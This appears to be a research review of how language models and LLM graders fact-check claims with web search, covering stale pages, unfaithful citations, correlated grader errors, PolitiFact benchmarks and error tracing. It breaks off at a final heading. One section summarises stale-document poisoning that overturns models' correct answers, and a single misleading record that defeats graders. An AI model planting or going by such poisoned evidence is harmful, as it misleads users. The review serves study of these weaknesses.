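Gemma failed 14 times with the menu, each time without opening a page. It made no errors when given the page, so its failures came from not opening one. Qwen3-8b still accepted 8 outdated claims when given the page, and 12 when the researchers also asked it for sources.

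Every claim in this experiment was false, so a model that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise gets a near-perfect score. This may explain why qwen3-8b, in the top row, accepted only one outdated claim with no evidence but 16 with the menu. On the paired claims, where that strategy fails, search raised qwen3-8b's accuracy by 27 points.

Besides making the model read a page, the experiment removes nine competing results and the choice of which page to open. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these steps separately on two models, using about 25 hard questions that each had previously got wrong. When they put the right page at the top of the first results, the models opened a source that settled the question in only 36 to 46% of attempts. Compared with ordinary search, this raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though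 the smaller gain could be due to chance. Putting the deciding passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 57 and 26 points, respectively.

In the same study, showing the models 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of the right documents their searches found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

*PaperAsk* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about scientific papers. Models failed on 12 to 18% of the checks when given the papers' addresses through web interfaces, and on 1 to 3% when given the full text. The web interfaces also differed in other ways, so the full text may not account for all of the improvement.

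When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet the full text of the documents their reports had cited, the share of clearly overstated conclusions fell only from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. Adding instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence lowered the shares to 12% and 25%, but the same instructions had much less effect without the documents.

### When the page itself is out of date

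A model that reads a whole page can still answer incorrectly because the page is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They added one outdated document to questions that models had answered correctly from memory. This overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

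Dates did little to prevent this. In 50 cases the researchers showed the models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second, and the models' answers changed little. When the researchers added an explanation of when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Search results often come with a publication date, but that date doesn't show whether something has replaced the page.

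Graders do better when they see the old and new versions together. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Each answer cited a replaced standard, and the grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no mention of the replacement. In another version of the test, the grader also saw a record that wrongly listed the old standard as current. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each grader caught.

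| Grader | Both texts | Both texts and a wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

One misleading line cancelled most of what the graders had worked out from the texts. Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every grader except Gemma. Both changes also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A snippet that calls someone "the current CEO" could plausibly mislead a grader as the wrong record did, but the study did not test snippets.

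Opening a page doesn't guarantee getting its latest version either. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put secret codes on their own web pages, changed the pages and asked AI services about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, so their answers could reflect an old version for between 30 minutes and a day or more. That delay would hardly affect the PayPal question, asked five months after the change, but it matters for breaking news.

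### Citations that contradict the answer

A citation suggests that a reader could confirm the answer by following the link. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful only when the cited page contradicts the value in the reply, so citing a page that doesn't mention the value doesn't count as unfaithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) instead call a citation unfaithful when the model did not rely on it, even if the page supports the answer. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in that sense, a figure that can't be compared with the ones below.

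Under the fixed menu, the share of answers contradicted by their own citations ranged from 1.0% (Luna) to 9.4% (qwen3-8b). These contradictions were concentrated in wrong answers. On open questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. In most of the stale cases, the model had linked to a page that would have shown that its answer was wrong.

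One easy safeguard would be to open the cited page and compare it with the answer. Based on these figures, this could catch about four in five outdated answers that come with a citation, if the comparison is as accurate as the researchers' grading. It would miss cases like the PayPal one, where the cited article was as outdated as the answer.

The models also made many mistakes when the outdated statement appeared among true ones. gpt-oss-20b judged 92.4% of single claims correctly but failed to pick out the outdated line in 22% of the fact sheets, and qwen3-8b failed in 33%. The comparison is rough because the fact sheets covered only three of the six subjects, but it favours checking claims one at a time, as SAFE does.

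The models sometimes seemed to lose track of the question while reading. When the researchers reran 157 failed fact sheets and repeated the full prompt after each opened page, 41 were correct. The experiment had no comparison group that tried again without the repeated prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt alone.

### Inside the models

Walters and colleagues studied why models sometimes fail even when the prompt contains the right page. They gave three open models prompts that stated an outdated claim, such as that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United, and then included the player's current Wikipedia page, which in Gordon's case names Barcelona. They looked at the scores each model gave to the two clubs at each layer, the successive stages of computation that lead to the next word.

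When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club's score rose above the old club's in the upper layers and stayed higher. When it failed, the new club scored higher for some layers, but the old club scored higher in the last layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b's failures the old club scored higher throughout. In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even in failures, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in successes.

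So the models did not simply ignore the page, at least in these cases. The analysis does not prove what caused the wrong answers, because the researchers observed the scores without altering them. It also can't show that the models' training caused the errors, since the prompt itself contained the old club. There were also few failures, with only nine for gemma-4-31b.

In a related experiment, Ahmed and colleagues copied the part of a model's internal state that represents the question's date from a prompt in which a document was still valid into one in which it had expired. This moved the model back towards the old answer, which is evidence that large models can use such dates, even though they often fail to.

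### Failures that models share

A second model catches fewer of the first one's errors if both tend to fail on the same prompts. Walters and colleagues tested whether the prompts that Luna failed with its own search were also harder for the seven configurations with the fixed menu. These configurations gave stale answers in 12 of 93 cases (13%) where Luna had given one, compared with 61 of 1,215 cases (5%) where it had not. For unfaithful citations, the rates were 20% and 5%. Luna was one of the seven, so part of this overlap may be Luna repeating its own mistakes.

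The same tendency appears without search. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a grader tended to overrate weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

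Panels of graders suffer from this as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. If n graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For ten graders this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. If all ten also read the same misleading snippets, their errors would presumably be even more alike.

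### Graders that see only snippets

Walters and colleagues studied models that could open pages but often didn't. The graders in SAFE and SAGE see only snippets and can't open pages. None of these studies measured how a grader with this limit handles recent changes, so the likely effects are an inference.

Such a grader would probably struggle most with facts like the new clauses in drug labels. If the snippets contained nothing useful, it could not open the label, so it would have to abstain or rely on outdated memory. For facts like an athlete's club, it would often see both the old and new values, perhaps without their dates if it worked from summaries as SAGE does.

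The resulting errors would be systematic, because a grader that relies on the old value accepts outdated answers and rejects current ones. Suppose a developer uses this grader to compare a model with and without search. Even if search corrected many of the model's answers, the grader would mark some of those corrections wrong, making the benefit of search look smaller than it is.

It is much harder to say how often this would happen. The gap between 6.4% and 1.3% is not an estimate of it, for two reasons. The gap compares answers from different models to different questions, and a grader that could not open pages would also face the cases in which these models chose to read further.

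A short text can still be enough for a grader. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a grader shown only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. However, they selected the passages closest to the claims being tested, whereas a search engine picks snippets to match a query, without access to the answer being graded. A reasonable compromise would be to start with snippets and open pages when the snippets disagree or don't contain the value in question. The grader would then have opened the full page for at least 20 of the 47 athletes and for nearly all of the drug labels.

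## Political claims: web search compared with curated summaries

For many political claims, a web search can find an article with a professional fact-checker's verdict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such articles help by testing 15 models on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Some models could search the web, and in some tests the models received summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

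### Six labels and a database of answers

PolitiFact rates claims as True, Mostly true, Half true, Mostly false, False or Pants on fire, which means false and ridiculous. It gave a rating of False to a claim that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land, and Mostly false to Mike Pence's claim that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's.

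Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of the six labels or "not enough information". The main results cover 6,137 claims from 2007 to October 2024.

GPT-3.5 summarized each of 24,451 PolitiFact articles in a paragraph, and the researchers added PolitiFact's rating at the end. For each claim, a program retrieved the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning. The top six included the summary of the article about that claim 98% of the time.

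The table shows macro F1, with six summaries where the models received any.

| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Summaries | Summaries and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
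| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

(OpenAI's search models are separate versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so search may not be the only difference.)

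The closed-book scores are very low. GPT-4o labelled 27% of the claims correctly, less than the 31% it would have got by always answering "False". But the scoring is harsh, because it penalises a model as much for labelling a "Mostly true" claim "True" as for labelling it "Pants on fire".

Web search raised accuracy from 27% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 27% to 61% for GPT-4o mini, removing 68% and 47% of their errors, respectively. With curated summaries instead, both models reached 86%. Compared with summaries alone, using both sources raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly but lowered GPT-4o mini's, perhaps because the search results distracted it.

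DeVerna and colleagues report that summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. The table's absolute scores are a better guide than this average of relative increases, which depend heavily on the starting score. Llama 3.2 11B has the largest increase, 351%, because it rose from 0.15 to 0.66 with nine summaries. GPT-4o Search has the smallest, 21%, but the highest final score.

### Why the Gemini scores fell with search

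Search lowered macro F1 by 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.04 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Only 14 of Flash's 6,137 answers contained links, and none of Flash Thinking's did, which suggested to DeVerna and colleagues that the models had trouble finding useful sources. The instructions didn't ask for links, though, so their absence doesn't show whether the models searched or, if they did, whether they found anything.

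More frequent abstention could also explain the drop, because abstaining on a claim that has a rating lowers recall but not precision. With search, Flash's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.25 while its precision rose from 0.38 to 0.39, and Flash Thinking's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.28 while its precision rose from 0.37 to 0.38. The cause remains uncertain because a change in which labels the models favoured could have a similar effect, and the paper doesn't report how many times Gemini abstained with search alone.

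The paper's analysis of abstentions covers only the tests with summaries. In those tests, the models usually abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, but often on the wrong ones. When the matching summary was missing, they frequently gave a rating, although they were instructed to abstain if the summaries were irrelevant. A developer therefore couldn't rely on these models to flag claims that the database doesn't cover.

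### Larger models and curated summaries

Within the Llama 3.2 family, larger models gained more from summaries. With six summaries, accuracy rose from 20% to 41% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 20% to 66% for the 11-billion and from 24% to 81% for the 90-billion. The summaries removed 26%, 58% and 75% of their errors, respectively. The smallest model still got most claims wrong even though its prompt almost always included PolitiFact's rating, so its main problem was failing to use the text it was given. Without summaries or search results, it had labelled roughly 70% of all claims Mostly false.

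The pattern doesn't hold across companies, or even across the Gemini models. Among standard models, those without reasoning or search, the average gain in macro F1 ranged from 0.26 for Llama 3B to 0.66 for GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper model. GPT-4o gained slightly less because it started higher and both OpenAI models finished near 0.90. Gemini 2.0 Pro finished below the cheaper Flash Lite. Greater size seems to help little once a model can reliably find and use the right summary.

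### What the search models cited

Without summaries, GPT-4o Search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers and GPT-4o mini Search in 44%. Only about 64% of their answers contained any link, and roughly seven in ten of those linked to the article that gave the rating.

These figures imply a minimum accuracy for each model on the claims where it did not link to the matching PolitiFact article. If GPT-4o Search was right every time it linked to the article, it must have been right on 57% of the other claims to reach 77% overall. That is about twice its closed-book accuracy. It may have used other sources, or read the PolitiFact article without linking to it. For GPT-4o mini Search, the same calculation gives 30%, barely above its closed-book 27%. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain could therefore have come from finding PolitiFact's article, but if it sometimes misread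 the articles it cited, its accuracy on the other claims was higher than 30%.

Both models also often cited FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored nearly 99% of the cited sources as "Generally Credible", according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. NewsGuard rates whole sites, so this doesn't show that the cited pages supported the answers.

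The sources leaned left, even without PolitiFact, and DeVerna and colleagues call this a "strong liberal bias". Their measure runs from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter to +1 for one that only Republicans shared, and PolitiFact scores about −0.3. The score reflects who shares a site and does not directly measure whether its articles are slanted. The researchers leave open whether the models, their search systems or the mix of reliable sites on the web caused the lean. The lean could still make some users distrust the verdicts.

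### Finding the verdict and copying it

The summaries were accurate. One of the researchers and a trained student each compared 100 of them with the original articles. One rated all 100 faithful, and the other rated 97 faithful and three slightly inaccurate. With no serious errors in 100 summaries, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%. Summarising evidence therefore doesn't have to introduce serious errors, although that is a risk in a system like SAGE.

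But GPT-3.5 had a much easier task than SAGE's summariser. It summarised a whole article about one claim and was given the rating, whereas SAGE condenses a few snippets that may not contain the answer. The faithfulness check also covered false statements, not omissions, and SAGE rejected the correct answer about Donnie Yen because of a missing fact.

The bigger problem is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, which the researchers also used as the correct answer for scoring. A model could score very well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model with the rating in its prompt needs to do little reasoning. Removing the ratings would have made the test fairer, although the summaries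 would still have contained the articles' conclusions.

*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) reports a similar test. Three annotators went through the PolitiFact articles for 2,982 claims and deleted the ratings and any commentary that revealed them, about 18% of the text. The table shows macro F1 on five labels because the researchers merged "False" with "Pants on fire".

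| Model | Original article | Without verdict and commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Random guessing would score about 0.20, so two of the three models lost almost all their ability to rate the claims. Gemma scored highest with the original articles but lowest without the text that gave away the verdicts. People could apparently still rate the claims from the remaining facts. On a sample of 200 claims, the three annotators' ratings and PolitiFact's own agreed with a kappa of 0.71 (using a version of the measure for more than two raters). However, the annotators may have remembered some ratings from cleaning the articles. They also deleted sentences that connected one fact to another, so the models lost some useful reasoning along with the verdicts.

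These are small models, and larger ones would probably do better. When Shukla and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B break each claim into questions and answer them from the cleaned articles, it scored 0.38. That is still far below the 0.84 that Llama 3.2 90B reached with DeVerna and colleagues' summaries, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

Fact-checking datasets have had this problem for years. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) trained one model on only the evidence and another on only the claims. On PolitiFact claims, the evidence-only model predicted the rating much better, presumably because the evidence often revealed it. On Snopes claims, the evidence-only model had no such advantage.

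Copying doesn't explain all of the newer study's results. The scores for each label imply that GPT-4o Search with summaries made about 500 errors, about 300 of them on Pants on fire claims, most of which it seems to have labelled False. Missing summaries could explain at most about 120 of those. So in many cases the model was given PolitiFact's rating and still chose a milder one. These errors matter little to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, since both labels mean that it isn't.

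### Search without the fact-checks

If much of the benefit of search comes from finding published verdicts, that benefit should shrink when fact-checks are excluded. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues searched for evidence on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, excluding well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet with words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". Four Llama 3 models rated the claims on a five-label scale, both with up to ten snippets and with none.

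| Model | Macro F1 without snippets | With snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Snippets removed only 5 to 7% of the models' errors, while web search removed 47% and 68% of the errors in the two GPT models. Excluding fact-checks is only one possible reason for the smaller gain, because Sahitaj and colleagues also used weaker models, searched once for each claim and never opened a page. The smallest model gained the most on this scale (0.043) and Llama 3.1 70B the least (0.021), contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models benefit most from evidence.

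Even a search that excludes fact-checks can return evidence that was not available when the claim was made. One claim came from a *New York Times* editorial of June 14, 2017, which linked a map from Sarah Palin's political committee to the shooting of Congresswoman Gabby Giffords. The search returned a later report that the newspaper had issued a correction, and Llama 3.3 70B cited the correction when it labelled the claim False.

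Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, estimated how much evidence published after a claim raises a model's score. They took claims from AVeriTeC, removed evidence from fact-checking sites and dated the remaining pages where possible. A model scored 78.2% with only the pages known to predate the claim and 84.4% with all the remaining pages. They attribute about half of this 6.3-point gain (calculated before rounding) to hindsight. The rest arose because the date filter also removed pages they couldn't date. They found almost no difference on a second collection, QuanTemp++, where only 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim.

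When a chatbot user asks about a new rumour, there is no later evidence or published fact-check to draw on, so both kinds of study probably overstate how well the same system would answer. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their models might do worse on breaking news, which they didn't test.

### Agreement with PolitiFact is not the same as truth

All these scores use a fact-checker's verdict as the reference answer, and that verdict can be wrong or go out of date. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts that repeated it until May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory origin was gaining serious attention.

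A high score against one fact-checker also doesn't guarantee a high score against others. *Fact-check?* (2026) discusses a comparison from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues, 2026) in which three professionals rated 188 social media posts as true, false or uncertain. The chatbot Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9% of the time. GPT-4o Search with summaries matched PolitiFact on 92% of claims, even on a finer six-point scale, but its prompt included PolitiFact's ratings. The model might agree much less often with fact-checkers independent of PolitiFact.

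### Newer models

DeVerna and colleagues published their paper at a conference in July 2026, but the newest models they tested date from March 2025. Later studies have tested newer models on related tasks, though none repeats the full comparison between search and summaries.

The Gemini result is the most likely to be out of date. Gemini 3 Pro came first in FACTS Search. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with search, including two Gemini 3 models, on questions about that day's BBC news. The best systems got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. But those questions had definite answers in a news report, which makes them easier than deciding whether a politician's statement is half true.

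Newer models still have trouble reproducing PolitiFact's ratings. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and the researchers used a cut-off to sort the claims into two classes. Macro F1 was 0.725. The model caught 91% of the false or mostly false claims but recognised only 66% of the true or mostly true ones. Because only 201 claims were true or mostly true, the claims it classed as true included more false ones (about 180) than true ones (about 132).

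Abstention has become a larger share of the errors in at least one test. *LiveFact* (2026), a collection of recent news claims, includes 1,390 false claims that the supplied evidence contradicts. GPT-5.2 labelled 83.24% of them false, abstained on 16.55% and gave a wrong verdict on only 0.22%, or about three claims. A single accuracy score would count the abstentions the same as wrong verdicts.

Chatbots did well in two small tests. In *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the right verdict on all ten claims and Google's AI Mode on nine. Copying may have helped here too, since a search on one claim, about a property linked to the Obamas, brought up Snopes's "False" rating directly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia.

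The British charity Full Fact also tested chatbots and found errors about wars, AI-generated images and the royal family. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models tested were out of date.

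## Tracing errors: evidence not found and evidence misjudged

A search-based check can give a wrong verdict because the search missed the evidence or because the grader misjudged it. DeVerna and colleagues attributed errors mainly to limited access to information, but their prompts contained PolitiFact's ratings, so they couldn't separate the two causes. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate them by recording what evidence remained after each stage of a check.

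### Four stages and four rules

Retrieval, the first stage, takes a query and returns up to 40 passages from a collection. Search control sets each query and determines whether to search again. Selection picks at most eight passages for the grader to read, and judgement produces the verdict.

If S is the collection, c is the claim and qₜ is the query in round t, then

passages found so far Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ combined with Retrieve(qₜ, S)

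evidence for the grader Eₜ = Select(c, Uₜ)

and the grader judges c from the last E. Because selection starts again from all the passages after every round, a new passage can push out one that the grader needs. In the paper's invented example, the claim is that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A second search might find the passage about Alder but also bring in others that displace the one about who founded Acme.

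The grader marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives a confidence level. A program then checks each verdict against four validation rules and changes it to "not enough information" if it breaks any of them.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stance | "Supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the grader marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more |
| Coverage | For "supported", the grader must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts |
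| Conflict | "Conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict |
| Attribution | If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm who said what, and when |

The check of the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions went wrong only at the end. One search found the sentence that refutes the claim, and the selection step kept it. The grader marked the sentence as refuting the claim and its reasoning was correct, but it gave the verdict "supported". Since no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". A retrieval score would count this case as a success and an accuracy score would count it as a failure, but neither would show that the grader's verdict contradicted its own reasoning.

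### When the evidence is easy to find

The study used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which both rely on Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters did the grading and made the search decisions. In the easy condition, the collections contained only evidence that human annotators had chosen, with 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search finds the evidence in such a small collection, so the remaining errors should come from later stages.

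A single search gave the grader the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the grader had the complete evidence. In two others, selection had dropped some of the evidence, and the remaining four runs had failed, for example because the grader's reply was in the wrong format.

Many of the errors were abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the grader had complete evidence for 33 of them. The grader abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that a rule then overturned.

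The attribution rule caused eight of the 18. It looks for reporting verbs and mistook the noun "states" for one in a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states. Over all 293 claims, it overturned ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than the system would have got by always answering "refuted". The problem is the attribution rule's badly designed trigger, not validation in general, since the conflict rule overturned five verdicts, all of which had been wrong.

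In five of the 18, as in the Labor Day example, the verdict contradicted the grader's reasoning. Taking the verdict from the marks on the passages would have given the right label in all five, but a rule that can only abstain cannot use the marks to correct a label.

The grader's own 15 abstentions are harder to call mistakes. In one case, the claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators treated this as a refutation, but a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated source, and the grader objected that this did not settle whether the event had happened. In others it failed to take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. (Claude proposed these categories, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.)

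### Ten graders with the same evidence

To see whether these errors were specific to one small model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten graders from eight model families the same evidence for all 293 claims. Annotators had labelled 215 of the claims supported or refuted, but every grader abstained on some of these, labelling them "not enough information". After validation, the number of abstentions ranged from 17 to 82 per grader. Larger models didn't always abstain less. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters abstained on 17 claims, while those with 27 billion and 122 billion abstained on 37 and 28.

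Across the ten graders, 391 of these 476 abstentions were the grader's own, and the rules produced the other 85. On 26 claims, at least seven graders abstained. In this test, the researchers didn't check whether the evidence was complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

The effect of the rules varied widely by model. With them, the smallest Qwen model had four more correct verdicts and another model had 15 fewer, mainly because that model often reported too little coverage for verdicts that were right. This test left out the attribution rule, so it understates how many correct verdicts would be lost under the full set. The Labor Day pattern appeared in eight of the ten graders, 27 times in all, and the marks on the passages pointed to the right label in 19 of those cases.

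### The same claims with full collections

In the hard condition, the model had to check the Wikipedia claims against a full copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages. For AVeriTeC, archived web pages replaced the annotators' answers. The researchers compared a single search with three procedures that allow repeated searches. In the gate procedure, the model judges after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. In the ledger procedure, it plans up to three questions and follows up on those still open. In the agent procedure, it chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read. The table shows accuracy in the easy and hard conditions, and the number of model calls in the hard one.

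| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81% → 62% | 74% → 57% | 65% → 36% | about 1 |
| Gate | 81% → 65% | 69% → 56% | 65% → 34% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81% → 63% | 70% → 57% | 64% → 37% | 4.6 |
| Agent | 80% → 66% | 67% → 52% | 65% → 42% | 7.7–10.9 |

Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the other procedures recovered the loss. The agent's lead on AVeriTeC could be due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search that used about a ninth as many calls. The agent also gave the grader complete evidence less often. A fourth procedure, which feeds the answer to one question into the next, lost 14 to 23 points in the easy condition, partly because a badly formatted intermediate reply counted as a failed check. The researchers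 therefore left it out of the hard condition.

The next table sorts the single-search errors on claims with annotated evidence by the first point at which evidence went missing.

| What happened | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Selection dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed | 4 | 2 |
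| The grader had it all and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The easy column alone would misleadingly suggest that only the grader needs work, because the researchers designed that condition so that search could hardly fail. Blaming missing evidence for 65 of the 90 errors, based on the hard column alone, would also be too simple.

The system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence both in the easy condition and when it searched all of Wikipedia, even though the number of claims for which the grader received complete evidence fell from 127 to 109. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on claims labelled "not enough information", where correct answers fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. In the easy condition, the collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, which made abstaining easy. With all of Wikipedia available, the search found related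 text and the grader usually chose "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether the evidence justified those verdicts, so some of the "not enough information" labels may be wrong.

For 60 AVeriTeC claims, the collection lacked at least one page the annotators had cited, but the system still got 23 of them right. For another 39 claims, the collection had all the cited pages, but correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. Search was part of the problem, since the grader received all the cited pages for only six of these claims. But the grader also had to work from raw web text instead of concise answers, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

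Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, argue that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Replacing retrieved evidence with annotated evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points on four datasets. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% with a single search, 47.6% when it could search repeatedly and 87.3% with the annotated evidence. However, AVeriTeC's annotators wrote their answers while working towards a verdict, so their evidence already contains some of the reasoning the grader would otherwise have to do. The gap of about 40 points between repeated search and annotated evidence therefore overstates what a perfect search engine would add.

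### When more searching helps

Requiring a checker to search more can raise the cost without improving accuracy. The system in *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) decides at each step whether to give a verdict or run another search, and it can answer without searching at all. With GPT-4o mini, the searches for 631 claims cost $0.44. Requiring at least one search per claim raised this to $0.83, and requiring two raised it to $0.87. The F1 score on true claims fell from 0.87 to 0.86 with one required search and to 0.84 with two. On false claims, it stayed at 0.67 with one and fell to 0.64 with two.

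The model also tended to repeat its queries, even when told to look for something new. When the search stopped as soon as two successive queries or sets of results were nearly the same, its cost fell to $0.29 and the scores did not drop.

Many of the claims in these tests needed no search. On two of the three other collections in the study, GPT-4o did at least as well without search. Forced searches could therefore add little, much like repeated searches in Pavlíček and colleagues' easy condition. Repeated searches did help SAGE, but each search returned at most three snippets, which left more for the next one to find.

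Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, studied much harder questions, which can take dozens of searches. They gave six models the same search engine and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question and got 74.1% right. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 and got 38.0% right. Between 77% and 94% of searches, depending on the model, added no new evidence. Long searches are probably more a symptom of failure than a cause, since a failing model will keep looking.

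Accuracy depended heavily on finding a document that contained the answer. On 366 questions, some models found one and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. For five of the six models, 52 to 64% of errors came after searches that had found no such document.

The sixth was Kimi K2.6, which had found at least one such document in 52% of its errors. Its accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of DeepSeek's errors came from not finding the evidence, so systems with similar scores can need different fixes.

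### Identical requests, different verdicts

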